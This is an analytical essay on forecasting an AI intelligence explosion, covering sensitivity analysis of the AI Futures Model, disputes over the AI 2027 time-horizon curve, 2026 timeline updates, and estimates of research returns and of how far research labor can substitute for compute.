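With sliders, a forecaster can do the simplest form of sensitivity analysis, which is to change one input and leave the others at their medians. This shows the effect of each change clearly, but only near the starting point. When the result depends on crossing a threshold, the method can miss the effect of changing two inputs together.

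The table uses the medians for research taste as an example, showing what happens if taste improves 20% faster, if further improvements get harder 20% more slowly, or both. The calculation holds coding and compute fixed and ignores the upper limit on taste.

| Change from the medians | Length of each doubling relative to the one before | Length of the tenth doubling relative to the first |
|---|---|---|
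| None | 121% | 5.4 times |
| Taste improves 20% faster | 104% | 1.4 times |
| Improvements get harder 20% more slowly | 101% | 1.1 times |
| Both | 90% | 0.4 times |

The two changes together produce an intelligence explosion, but neither alone makes progress speed up. A forecaster who tried them only separately might conclude that no error of this size could produce one.

The alternative is to draw all the inputs at random, run the model many times and work out how much of the variation in the results comes from each input. NREL, a US energy laboratory, does this with a model of aviation fuel production and distinguishes two measures. The first-order effect is the share of the variation that an input explains by itself, and the total effect also includes the share that comes from its interactions with other inputs.

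Suppose that two inputs are each equally likely to be high or low, and that progress accelerates only if both are high. A forecaster who starts with both low and raises one at a time sees no change and might dismiss both. But each input explains a third of the variation by itself, and their interaction explains the remaining third, so each has a total effect of two thirds. Analysts can safely fix an input at a single value only if its total effect is close to zero.

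In the AI Futures Model, the date of takeoff and its speed interact in this way. The LessWrong commenter noticed that a setting for the time-horizon trend, which should matter only before the Automated Coder arrives, also changed how long takeoff lasted afterwards. Takeoff lasted 2.7 years when each horizon doubling took 90% as long as the last, and more than four years when every doubling took equally long.

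One of the developers delayed the Automated Coder to around the start of 2040 in two ways, once by changing this setting and once by changing the current doubling time. Takeoff lasted four years and two months both times, so he concluded that the setting mattered mostly because it changed the starting date. The forecasters expect companies to add chips more slowly by 2040, so a later takeoff gets less help from new compute.

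One weakness of joint sampling is that forecasters must decide which inputs tend to be high together. AI Futures assumed that if AI coding improves quickly, AI taste probably does too. Among simulations that reach full coding automation in 2027, 35% accelerate more strongly than the earlier model did at its medians, twice the share among all simulations. This difference comes partly from inputs that affect progress both before and after full coding automation, and partly from the assumed correlation.

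Kokotajlo was not sure that early takeoffs would be the fast ones. He argued that if the Automated Coder arrives late, companies will have far more chips by then, which could make the takeoff extremely fast. The developer's test concerns the same stock of chips, but Kokotajlo puts more weight on its size than on how quickly it is still growing.

### What each model leaves out

The three models can't give a common ranking of inputs because they describe the process with different quantities. In Davidson's model, the size of the effective compute gap directly affects takeoff. The AI Futures Model has no single gap of this kind, and takeoff depends most on how fast research taste improves. In *GATE*, investment responds to the economy and is a further source of variation.

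Davidson includes hardware research and economic growth, but he doesn't treat good research judgment as a separate skill. The AI Futures model does, but it leaves out hardware research and economic growth. It also assumes that data improves in step with algorithms, although a shortage of data could slow progress.

In another simplification, the company divides its compute in fixed proportions among training, experiments and automated coders. A real company could move chips to whichever use had become the bottleneck. The developers considered calculating the best division at each moment but had trouble defining "best". For example, a company that cared only about its model at the end of the year would use all its compute for experiments first, then switch entirely to training.

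In December 2025, Kokotajlo thought that disputes about how to model takeoff mattered more than evidence about input values. If he was right, most of the uncertainty is about which model to use, and a sensitivity analysis of a single model can't capture it.

### The dispute over the AI 2027 curve

A critic writing as titotal had already objected to the structure of the group's earlier model, published with the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025. That model forecast when AI would match the best human coders. One version assumed that the time horizon would grow faster than exponentially, with each doubling taking less time than the last. According to titotal, this assumption largely determined the results, regardless of the input data.

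The arithmetic of such curves supports the objection. Suppose the first doubling takes six months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. Infinitely many doublings then fit into five years. If full coding automation is 15 doublings away, it arrives after about 48 months. Starting from a time horizon 64 times shorter adds six doublings but delays automation by less than six months. On an exponential curve with constant six-month doublings, the same change would delay it by three years. The faster curve makes the forecast look robust to errors in the starting measurement, but only because the curve's assumed shape largely determines the arrival date.

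In AI Futures' own comparison, the old model at its median inputs gave January 2027 with the faster-than-exponential curve and September 2028 with an exponential one, a difference of 20 months. A few years of data can't easily show which curve is right, because the two look similar over such a short period.

Because of problems like these, titotal recommended plans that would hold up under extreme uncertainty about AI. In their *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, the forecasters said they had never asked people to trust the model completely and also used other evidence. They argued that "vibes+modeling is better than just vibes alone", and they still considered the original model one of the best available.

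That reply defends the use of a model, but it doesn't show that the assumed curve was right. Explicit assumptions did have one benefit here: critics could find them and the forecasters could change them. The December model put full coding automation about five years later, and AI Futures traced the delay to four changes:

| Change | Approximate delay |
|---|---|
| New estimates of the inputs, mostly for the time-horizon trend | 1 year |
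| Less speed-up from AI before full coding automation | 2 years |
| Slower growth in the project's compute and human workforce | 1 year |
| Experimental compute added as an input to research | 1 year |

The largest delay came partly from an assumption that the forecasters hadn't noticed. The old model treated software improvements as if they never got harder to find, so a permanent doubling of research effort would have doubled the pace of progress forever. This is equivalent to setting β to zero in the growth equation. The old model also had a bug that exaggerated how much AI systems would help between now and full coding automation.

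The newer model still depends on the shape of the time-horizon curve. With Kokotajlo's settings, switching to an exponential curve moved the forecast for the Automated Coder from 2029 to 2034. Also using the more recent doubling time of about four months brought the forecast back to 2030. Kokotajlo prefers a faster-than-exponential curve on theoretical grounds. If AI eventually outperforms people at tasks of any length, its time horizon must become infinite at a finite date, which an exponential curve never allows.

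### The updates of April and August 2026

The forecasts then moved earlier again in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. One of their reasons was that events seemed to be following the *AI 2027* scenario at about 65% of its pace.

In August, AI Futures added two ways to forecast when the Automated Coder will arrive that rely less on the time-horizon curve. One extrapolates the revenue of the leading AI company. The other extrapolates coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up the company's software engineers. An uplift of 1 means AI gives no help, so the forecasters extrapolate the uplift minus 1.

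Kokotajlo's median estimates for the simplest version are an uplift of 2 today, a doubling time of five months and an uplift of 20 at the Automated Coder. The doubling time applies to the uplift minus 1, which must grow from 1 to 19. That takes a little over four doublings, or 21 months. The calculation is simple enough that readers can see how the date depends on each estimate.

| Estimates used | Time to the Automated Coder |
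|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's medians | 21 months |
| Current uplift of 1.04 | 44 months |
| Current uplift of 4 | 13 months |
| Doubling time of 3.5 months | 15 months |
| Uplift of 32 at the Automated Coder | 25 months |
| Current uplift of 4 and doubling time of 3.5 months | 9 months |

The current uplift matters most here, and the evidence for it conflicts. The 1.04 figure is the low end of a METR study, which probably missed some of the people AI helps most because they were less willing to take part. Anthropic's employees gave an average estimate of 4 in an April 2026 survey, but people tend to overestimate how much AI speeds them up. An error in the uplift needed for full automation matters much less, since even a 60% increase adds less than one doubling.

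All three methods gave similar dates, which Kokotajlo took as a reason for somewhat more confidence. But the same people chose the inputs for all three. They tried not to look at the results while choosing, though Lifland saw the simple uplift model's output before he set his uplift values. They acknowledged that they might have unconsciously favoured their existing views.

The August update also changed the takeoff forecast. The model now simulates the training run of the leading AI, so the company has to train a system before it can benefit from better algorithms. This change, which is close to Ord's point about generation times, makes very fast takeoffs less likely. In the other direction, Lifland raised his estimate of how quickly AI taste improves, from 2.1 to 2.3 on the model's scale, because of early results from a test of research taste. Brendan Halstead, the third forecaster, used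 2.69, and Kokotajlo kept his value of 3.

Halstead used explicit rules to adjust the results for takeoff, which here means the time from the Automated Coder to AI that matches the best human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. To allow for automated chip design and production, he set a maximum length for each simulated takeoff, with equal chances of two years, five years, ten years or no maximum. In a quarter of the simulations he also set a minimum of six months, in case real research has delays that the equations miss. The maximums alone guarantee at least a 50% chance that takeoff lasts no more than five years.

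### The result that the model did not expect

Less than three months later, on November 5, METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) inferred from this that AI was making overall progress 1.7 times as fast. Even Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive of the three, had given less than a 4% chance of such a large effect by November.

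This is much more than making each researcher 1.7 times as productive, because extra labor speeds up progress less than proportionally.

Every forecaster in the group now expects the Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow things down. Before the update, Kokotajlo had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The group also gives a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. It reached these views by comparing several methods:

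| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Linear extrapolation of research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extrapolation of Anthropic's reported levels of research automation | Late 2027 |
| Growth in research speed-up per point of AI capability | July or December 2027 |
| Exponential extrapolation of the labor speed-up that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| AI Futures Model, using only simulations that match the 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |

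The last method keeps the model's equations and original ranges but discards every simulation that disagrees with the November estimate. This is a kind of joint analysis, because an observation about one output changes the likely values of many inputs at once. The surviving simulations usually have AI research taste that already matched a median human researcher in September 2026, which helps explain why they reach the next milestone so soon.

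The surviving simulations also come from the edge of the original distribution. The forecasters chose their ranges to represent what they thought likely and had little reason to get the most extreme few percent exactly right, but the February date depends on that few percent. Adding an estimate for May 2026, when the speed-up was about 1.2, makes the forecast later, because in most of the surviving simulations the speed-up grew even faster between May and November than that estimate implies.

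METR was uncertain about its estimate and would not have been surprised by any overall acceleration from 1.3 to 3 times. If AI caused 80% of the acceleration throughout that range, AI's contribution could be from about 1.2 to 2.5 times, and the low end would mean that little had changed since May.

Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic to produce the report, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). They measured progress by scores on well-specified tests. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but said it was hard to tell exactly how much. Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, saying it could help competitors, so outsiders can't check whether 1.7 is a better estimate than 1.3.

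Data from other companies suggest slower progress. Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares forecasts with internal figures on how OpenAI and Google use AI. From June to October, the length of real research tasks that OpenAI's systems could complete with an 80% success rate grew much more slowly than *AI 2027* or extrapolations of METR's trend implied. Naam used little or no data from Anthropic, which had published less detail, so his evidence doesn't refute METR's estimate, but it weakens the case for applying it to the whole industry.

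The blogger Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He agrees with the direction of the update but thinks forecasters should have made much of that update months earlier, when AI companies were already describing faster internal progress. He also warns that small changes in how fast progress accelerates can greatly change when things happen.

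Lifland and colleagues looked for the cause of their model's error in both its inputs and its structure but reached no firm conclusion. Discarding the simulations that don't fit is a reasonable correction if an input was wrong. But if the equations were wrong, the remaining simulations may match November's figure and still give the wrong speed after that.

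## Estimates of the returns to AI research

A software feedback loop speeds up only while the returns to research, r, are above 1. Researchers estimate r from historical data by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. Because growth compounds, they use logarithms to calculate both rates. If efficiency triples every year while research effort doubles, r is ln 3 / ln 2, or about 1.6.

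The method is exact only if research effort has grown and software has improved at steady rates for a long time. When research effort grows steadily but software progress is still speeding up, the ratio underestimates r because progress hasn't yet caught up with the extra effort. When progress is slowing down, it overestimates r.

### Evidence from the wider economy

The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues compared growth rates in this way in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). They found that keeping up the same rate of progress took more and more research in fields such as computer hardware, agriculture and drug development. Their broadest case is the US economy's total factor productivity, the part of economic output that growth in labor and capital doesn't explain. This productivity grew by 1.41% a year from 1948 to 2014 while research effort grew by 5.15%, so r is about 0.27.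 Their own method gives about 0.32, which means that research effort has to double roughly three times for productivity to double once.

Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, fitted the growth equation to the same data with random fluctuations added. They estimated r at about 0.25, with a standard error of 0.06, assuming that research helps at all. Without that assumption, r can't be estimated reliably, because the data can't rule out a λ of zero, which would mean that the measured research effort had no effect on productivity. The two series also rose so closely together that 67 years of data carry about as much information as three independent observations for estimating λ and β separately.

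Much of the difficulty is in deciding what counts as research effort. Bloom and colleagues wanted to include the falling price of light, but they couldn't assemble a record of all the research behind it, which included work on electric generators, fluorescent bulbs and LEDs. In a young field, choosing a narrow or a broad definition can change the estimate of r a great deal. Erdil and colleagues point out that the number of people working on the best chess programs can grow much faster than the number working on game-playing programs worldwide, because it starts from a lower base.

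Software efficiency is hard to measure too, because nobody observes it directly. Chess is one of the easier cases because chess programs have ratings, and developers know how much a program's rating rises on faster hardware. Doubling the speed of the program Stockfish raises its rating by about 100 points. Researchers can therefore convert each new version's rating gain into an efficiency gain and follow progress in detail from 2013 to 2024, including a sharp jump in 2020 when Stockfish adopted neural networks. There is much less data on language models.

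### Three fields of AI research

Ho and Whitfill applied the method to computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and language models. For each field, they used an existing estimate of how fast training efficiency had improved and measured research effort by counting papers on matching topics in OpenAlex, a database of research publications.

Ho and Whitfill had only one average growth rate of efficiency for each field, which is too little data for an ordinary statistical fit. They therefore used Bayesian inference, which starts with a broad range of possible values and gives more weight to those that fit the data. The starting range matters more than usual with so little data, and they chose one meant to favor no particular result.

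The central estimates of r range from 1.2 to 1.9, with the highest for language models. The 90% credible interval for language models is 1.069 to 3.212, which is entirely above the threshold of 1, but only just. The intervals for the other two fields, 0.727 to 2.094 and 0.380 to 2.708, both include the threshold.

The widest interval includes both slowing and accelerating progress. With β at 1 in the growth equation, each doubling of software quality takes 54% longer than the one before if r is 0.38, and less than a third as long if r is 2.708. The intervals depend on the equation being right and on papers being a good measure of research effort, so they include uncertainty about the parameters but not about the model's structure.

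### A calculation from OpenAI's inputs

A count of papers is a poor measure of the people and chips inside AI companies, so Ho and Whitfill made a second estimate using OpenAI's inputs from 2022 to 2025. In their figures, the company's spending on compute grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold, while training efficiency roughly tripled.

To combine the two inputs, they weighted each by its share of research spending. A company that spends efficiently will move money between salaries and chips until an extra dollar brings the same progress when spent on either. At that point, an input's share of spending equals its elasticity. They estimated compute's share at about two thirds, from a range of 59% to 75%. The low end comes from OpenAI's 2024 budget, with $1 billion for research compute and $700 million for salaries.

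With these weights, research effort grew about 3.2-fold a year and r is about 0.96. Cunningham and colleagues used the same method but assumed that research effort and algorithmic efficiency both tripled each year, so their r is exactly 1.

Both values come from attributing past progress to staff and compute growing together. In a software feedback loop the stock of chips stays fixed, so only growth in labor helps. Ho and Whitfill argue that if labor accounts for a third of research effort, every estimate of r should be divided by three. That lowers the OpenAI figure to 0.32 and the range from the three research fields to between 0.4 and 0.6, all below 1.

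The division by three depends on compute's share of spending. With compute at 59% of spending, the OpenAI figure becomes 0.40, and at 75% it becomes 0.23. The division also assumes an elasticity of substitution of 1 between labor and compute. If the elasticity is lower, a shortage of compute could stop the acceleration whatever the value of r.

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson are more optimistic about the loop in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), concluding that software progress alone could plausibly make AI advance faster and faster on fixed hardware. Davidson and Houlden's median r of 1.2 implies the same, although they too lowered their estimate to account for fixed compute. Two of their five adjustments, made for this reason, reduce r from 4 to 1.7, a factor of about 2.4.

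So the size of the deduction explains only a small part of the disagreement. Davidson and Houlden start from 4, which already includes their upward adjustments, while Ho and Whitfill made none.

Davidson makes only a small deduction for experimental compute, from 4 to 3, because he thinks the most important experiments need about as much compute as training a leading model. Those training runs grew along with the supply of chips, so companies could not run many more such experiments than before. Growing compute therefore explains less of past progress than it might seem to. This deduction and the larger one for the scale of hardware are both judgments, and nobody has measured either effect well enough to replace them.

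### What the measurements miss

Both of Ho and Whitfill's measures of research effort leave out some of the work behind language models. The paper count (which Chan and colleagues describe as a count of authors) leaves out ideas from neighboring fields. For example, language models use residual connections, which let information skip layers of a network, and this idea drew heavily on computer vision research. The OpenAI figures leave out university research.

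Leaving some research out of the count makes r too low if that research grew more slowly than the rest. Staff and compute have probably grown more slowly at universities than at AI companies. If total research effort had doubled each year instead of growing 3.2-fold, the OpenAI calculation would give an r of 1.6 before any deduction for fixed compute. But university ideas may have contributed little if they don't work at the scale of the largest models. Leaving out a neighboring field that grew faster than the one counted makes r too high.

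The measure of output has a similar problem. The estimates of r use training efficiency, but the number of automated researchers depends on how efficiently finished models run. Chan and colleagues say nobody knows how similar the returns are for the two kinds of efficiency. They cite evidence that the price of running a model at a given level of performance has fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the level. Some of that fall came from better hardware, but if software improved running efficiency faster than training efficiency for the same research effort, r is higher for running efficiency.

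Estimates based on pretraining, the main training run on large amounts of text, also miss improvements made after pretraining, such as training on problems with checkable answers and better tools for using a finished model. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the move to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, was equivalent to a tenfold increase in pretraining compute. At the usual estimate of a threefold gain per year, that is about two years of progress. Counting it would raise r. But reasoning models also need much more compute to run, so the same chips can run fewer automated researchers.

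Data has the opposite effect on the estimate. In an essay that Cunningham and colleagues cite, Beren Millidge argues that most algorithmic progress is really progress in data. AI companies spend a lot on training data, which the calculations of research effort leave out. If this spending grew faster than staff and compute, total effort grew faster than the calculations assume, and the estimate of r is too high.

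How much this matters for a software loop depends on where new data comes from. Companies may be able to gain from filtering out poor text only once. Cunningham and colleagues think that data for later training may be easier to expand, since AI systems could help design the problems and environments that new models learn from. If AI systems can do this well, supplying data becomes part of the work they automate, but if they still need people to supply it, the historical r overestimates the returns in a software loop.

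Ho and Whitfill also had to assume that language-model efficiency improved at a constant rate, and they call the evidence for this quite weak. Progress may have accelerated with reasoning models. If it did, and research effort did not accelerate too, the simple ratio understates r.

### Software progress that needed more compute

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho et al., 2024), the usual source for the pace of software progress, estimates that the training compute needed for a given performance fell about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to trace this gain to particular inventions.

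The first experiments used small models, swapping modern components for older ones and measuring how much more compute the models needed to reach the same performance. Most of the modern components improved training efficiency by less than a factor of two. All the changes together, including the switch to the transformer (the design behind today's language models), made training 7.9 times as efficient. Multiplying the separate gains would have given 21.7, so combining gains measured one at a time can overstate their joint effect. Even with published estimates for better data and other improvements that the experiments didn't cover, the total gain stayed below 100-fold.

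Most of the missing progress seems to appear only at larger scales. Gundlach and colleagues compared the transformer with the LSTM, an older kind of network for processing text. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a higher one. When they extrapolated both trends to 2023 levels of training compute, the transformer's advantage grew to 352-fold, even though their transformer followed an early, less efficient rule for dividing compute between model size and training data.

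The other large gain, 3.7-fold at 2023 budgets, came from replacing that rule with a better one, known as Chinchilla scaling. Including the smaller improvements, the total gain is about 3,360-fold, or 2.1-fold a year. The transformer and Chinchilla scaling account for 88% of that total, measured in logarithms.

A developer who never bought more chips would have gained much less. At a small compute budget of 10^16 arithmetic operations, all the software progress from 2012 to 2023 may have improved efficiency only about 20-fold. Gundlach and colleagues compare this with Moore's law, the steady improvement of computer chips, which would have given a 32-fold gain in ten years.

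The same experiments show that the growth rate of software efficiency depends on which model is used for comparison. Suppose a company builds ever larger models with a design called mixture of experts, in which only part of the network processes each piece of text. Their efficiency relative to an LSTM grows by about 63% a year, because the transformer's advantage grows with scale. But they are always about twice as efficient as an ordinary transformer, so the growth rate by that comparison is zero. A forecaster who divides these two rates by the same growth in research effort will get very different values of r from the same series of models.

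The exact figures are uncertain. The largest model in the experiments had 29 million parameters (adjustable numbers), and the 352-fold figure extends the trends to training budgets many thousands of times larger. Researchers have also spent years learning how to train transformers at scale and much less time on LSTMs, so better settings for LSTMs might narrow the gap. But Gundlach and colleagues cite an argument by Parker Whitfill that gives the figures some support. Whitfill argues that the historical estimates don't properly separate better software from larger scale, and that correcting them may reduce measured progress about tenfold. That would lower the 22,000-fold estimate to 2,200-fold, which is fairly close to 3,360-fold.

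### How growing compute can look like better software

Cunningham and colleagues use a simple formula to show what this could mean for a software loop. Researchers usually assume that capability is algorithmic efficiency multiplied by training compute, or C = A·T. They measure C and T, then divide to find A. An appendix to the paper considers an extreme alternative:

C = min(A, T) · T

Here better algorithms help only while A is below T. If T is 100, raising A from 50 to 100 doubles capability, from 5,000 to 10,000. Raising A further, to 1,000, adds nothing, because there isn't enough compute to use the better algorithms.

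If the company doubles its compute to 200 without changing its algorithms, capability rises from 10,000 to 40,000. Someone using the standard formula would divide capability by compute and conclude that A had doubled from 100 to 200, even though the algorithms were the same. If they credited that gain to research, their estimate of r would be too high.

A software loop would run into the same limit. Automated researchers might discover far better algorithms in a few months, but capability would stay at 10,000 until the company bought more chips. A high r measured while compute was growing could be accurate for that period and still be of little use for predicting what happens when compute is fixed.

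Another, more hopeful explanation for the historical pattern may be that companies found algorithms suited to large training runs because they expected to have more compute each year and looked for ways to use it. Researchers who had to work with fixed compute might look for different algorithms and find them. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that university labs already do this to some extent. Historical data can't easily separate the two explanations, because compute at the leading companies grew throughout the period.

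### What the published rates imply

Cunningham and colleagues list several estimates of how fast algorithms improve. The highest, tenfold a year, comes from Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), published in a newsletter for more opinionated or informal views. Like a 3.5-fold estimate by Whitfill and colleagues (2025), it covers later improvements as well as pretraining. For Gundlach and colleagues' work, the list gives 1.5-fold a year for small training runs and 2.5-fold for the largest. The 2.5-fold figure is a little higher than the 2.1-fold average in the revised version of their study.

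The table converts these and other rates into values of r. It assumes that research effort triples each year, as Cunningham and colleagues do. The last column divides r by three to allow for fixed compute, as Ho and Whitfill suggest.

| Software progress per year | What the rate describes | r | r with compute fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | Pretraining at small scale (Cunningham and colleagues' summary of Gundlach and colleagues) | 0.4 | 0.1 |
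| 2.1-fold | Pretraining as budgets grew, 2012–2023 (Gundlach and colleagues) | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| 2.6-fold | Training a model to GPT-2's level, 2019–2026 (Cunningham and colleagues) | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| 3-fold | Pretraining (Ho and colleagues) | 1.0 | 0.3 |
| 3.5-fold | Pretraining and later improvements (Whitfill and colleagues) | 1.1 | 0.4 |
| 6.3-fold | Training efficiency, doubling every 4.5 months (Chan and colleagues) | 1.7 | 0.6 |
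| 10-fold | Pretraining and later improvements (Epoch AI) | 2.1 | 0.7 |
| 16-fold | All software progress, doubling every three months (Davidson and Houlden) | 2.5 | 0.8 |

Before the deduction for compute, whether r is above or below 1 depends on which rate is used. The usual threefold estimate puts r exactly at 1, so a small error in either growth rate would move it above or below. Most of the higher rates include more kinds of progress, which makes them more relevant to a company that can use every kind of improvement. They are also harder to check, because someone has to judge how much pretraining compute would produce the same gain as a later improvement.

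With the deduction, every value is below 1. Given the same growth in research effort, software would have to improve more than 27-fold a year for r to exceed 1. If labor accounts for 41% of research effort, which is the upper end of Ho and Whitfill's range, about 15-fold is enough, and Davidson and Houlden's rate is just above that. An estimate of r above 1 on fixed compute therefore requires either a high estimate of software progress and a fairly large role for labor, or slower growth in research effort than the table assumes.

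Davidson and Houlden's own figures imply slower growth in research effort. They put r at 4 before adjusting it downward. With software improving 16-fold a year, that value implies that effort doubles each year. The estimate of 4 came from image-recognition research, where effort may have grown at a different pace than at today's AI companies.

The two growth rates also have to come from the same years. Cunningham and colleagues' threefold yearly rate of software progress comes from a 2024 study, before AI systems did much of the research. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months. If this use averaged 5% of research spending over those months, and all other research inputs kept tripling each year, research effort would have grown at a rate of nearly fivefold a year. Software efficiency would have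 had to grow as fast to keep r at 1. If it still only tripled each year, r would be about 0.7. The 5% is a guess, because public data are lacking.

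## Whether research labor can replace compute

Dividing r by three to allow for fixed compute assumes that the elasticity of substitution (σ) between research labor and experimental compute is exactly 1. At σ = 1, adding researchers always speeds up progress, but if σ is below 1, a given stock of chips limits the speed of progress however many researchers are added.

Many forecasters assume that σ is 1. Davidson and Houlden did, and so does METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), which took about 15 hours to build and write up. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) leaves experimental compute to future research, although such compute could be hard to replace with labor.

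### The substitution formula

Economists describe substitution between two inputs with the constant-elasticity formula:

Y = (αK^ρ + (1−α)L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Here Y is the pace of software progress, K is experimental compute and L is research labor, human or automated. All three equal 1 today, so a Y of 5 means progress five times as fast as now. The weight α (alpha) shows how much compute matters at the starting point. With α at 0.5, 1% more compute speeds up progress by 0.5%, and so does 1% more labor. The exponent ρ (rho) comes from the elasticity of substitution:

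ρ = (σ − 1) / σ

As σ approaches 1, ρ approaches 0 and the formula turns into K^α × L^(1−α), which economists call Cobb-Douglas. When σ is below 1, ρ is negative, so the labor term shrinks toward zero as L grows. If compute stays at 1, output therefore has a ceiling of α^(1/ρ). With α at 0.5, the ceiling is 2 when ρ is −1, about 5.7 when ρ is −0.4, and 32 when ρ is −0.2.

The table shows how many times faster than today progress would be with more labor and the same compute, with α at 0.5.

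| ρ | σ | 10 times the labor | 1,000 times | 100,000 times | Unlimited labor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 3.2 | 32 | 316 | no ceiling |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 3.0 | 18 | 66 | 1,024 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 20 | 32 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.5 | 5.7 |
| −1 | 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |

The first three rows are almost the same at ten times the labor. A company that had multiplied its research labor tenfold would therefore struggle to tell from its own progress whether it faced a ceiling of 32, 1,024 or no ceiling at all.

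The ceiling also depends on α, which gets much less attention. Ho and Whitfill estimated that compute accounts for two thirds of research spending. With α at two thirds, the ceiling falls from 32 to 7.6 when ρ is −0.2, and from 5.7 to 2.8 when ρ is −0.4.

### When a software loop can keep accelerating

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, put this formula inside the growth equation for software. Research effort becomes a combination of compute and labor. They worked out when software quality would grow explosively after full automation if the stock of chips stays fixed, and in terms of λ, β and r the conditions are:

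| σ | Condition for an explosion | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Above 1 | λ > β | r is above 1 |
| Exactly 1 | (1−α)λ > β | r multiplied by labor's weight is above 1 |
| Below 1 | β < 0 | Improvements get easier to find as software gets better |

Whitfill and Wu consider the last condition fairly implausible. If improvements got easier to find, a fixed team of human researchers could produce an explosion without help from AI.

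These conditions describe the long run. With σ below 1, progress can still speed up for a while before the shortage of compute ends the acceleration. Labor's elasticity starts at 1−α and falls as labor becomes more plentiful, and progress keeps speeding up as long as this elasticity multiplied by r is above 1. Suppose α is 0.5 and r is 4, the value Davidson and Houlden reached before they lowered it to account for fixed compute. Progress then speeds up until research labor has grown 243-fold if ρ is −0.2, 16-fold if it is −0.4, and threefold if it is −1.

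A sudden jump in labor uses up much of this room for faster progress. Davidson and Houlden assume that full automation multiplies research labor 900-fold at once. With ρ at −0.2, this would make progress about ten times as fast, but labor's elasticity would fall to 0.2. Progress would then speed up further only if r were above 4.9, whereas the threshold would be 2 if σ were 1. A company could therefore get a large one-time gain from automation and then see its progress slow.

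### An estimate from company budgets

Whitfill and Wu were also the first to estimate σ for leading AI companies. They collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, covering 2014 to 2024 for DeepMind and shorter periods for the others.

Nobody has deliberately varied labor and compute inside these companies, so Whitfill and Wu inferred σ from how the companies responded to prices. Chips have become much cheaper relative to researchers. Suppose that the price of compute halves while wages stay the same. A company that minimizes its costs will then use twice as much compute per researcher if σ is 1, four times as much if σ is 2, and no more than before if σ is 0. In logarithms, the relationship is a straight line with σ as its slope:

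log(compute per researcher) = σ × log(wage / price of compute) + constant

They fitted this line to 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, with a separate constant for each company. The slope was 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34. If this estimate is right, labor can easily replace compute, and the loop needs only an r above 1.

Whitfill and Wu then tried a second version, because researchers may need larger experiments as the leading models get larger. A test on a tiny model may not reveal what works in a model thousands of times its size. This version replaces compute with the number of near-frontier experiments a company can run, which is its research compute divided by the compute it uses to train its models. The estimate of σ was −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. A negative σ is impossible in theory, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero.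 If σ is zero, extra labor would not speed up progress without more experiments.

### Why the same data give opposite answers

The two versions differ on whether research compute became cheaper or more expensive. Suppose, with invented numbers, that wages stay constant and the price of compute falls tenfold, while the size of the largest training runs and the research compute used per researcher both grow 1,000-fold.

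In the first version, the company responded to a tenfold cut in the price of compute by using 1,000 times as much of it per researcher, which puts σ at 3. In the second version, each experiment became 100 times as expensive, because it needed 1,000 times as much compute at a tenth of the price. The company still ran as many experiments per researcher as before. It seems to have had no way to use labor instead, so σ is 0.

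The estimate near zero also partly reflects a gap in the data. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly record of research compute, so they estimated it as one third of each company's training compute. They took this ratio from a news report about OpenAI's spending in 2024 and applied it to every company and year. This assumption kept the number of near-frontier experiments constant. In the data, a company that runs the same number of experiments whatever they cost looks exactly like one that can't replace them with labor. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that the second estimate could be badly wrong for this reason.

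The one-third ratio is doubtful because it conflicts with the 90% share for experiments that Cunningham and colleagues cite. The conflict may come from differences in classification, since a company's accounts can count large experiments as training.

The estimates of training compute, which come from published models, are also too low. They imply that OpenAI used roughly $30 million of research compute in 2023 and 2024, but it spent about $1 billion in 2024 alone. Underestimating compute by the same factor every year would not change the estimate of σ, but a factor that changed with chip prices would bias it.

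Whitfill and Wu find arguments for both versions. The first version uses somewhat better data. However, if it described research correctly, adding training compute to the calculation should not have changed σ, but σ changed by 2.7.

### How well the estimates hold up

Whitfill and Wu repeated the analysis with different samples and methods:

| Sample or method | σ using compute | σ using near-frontier experiments |
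|---|---|---|
| Main estimates | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| Only 2020 and later | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| Only DeepMind | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Local wages used to isolate price effects | 2.77 | 0.13 |
| Adjusted price of compute | 0.89 | −0.13 |

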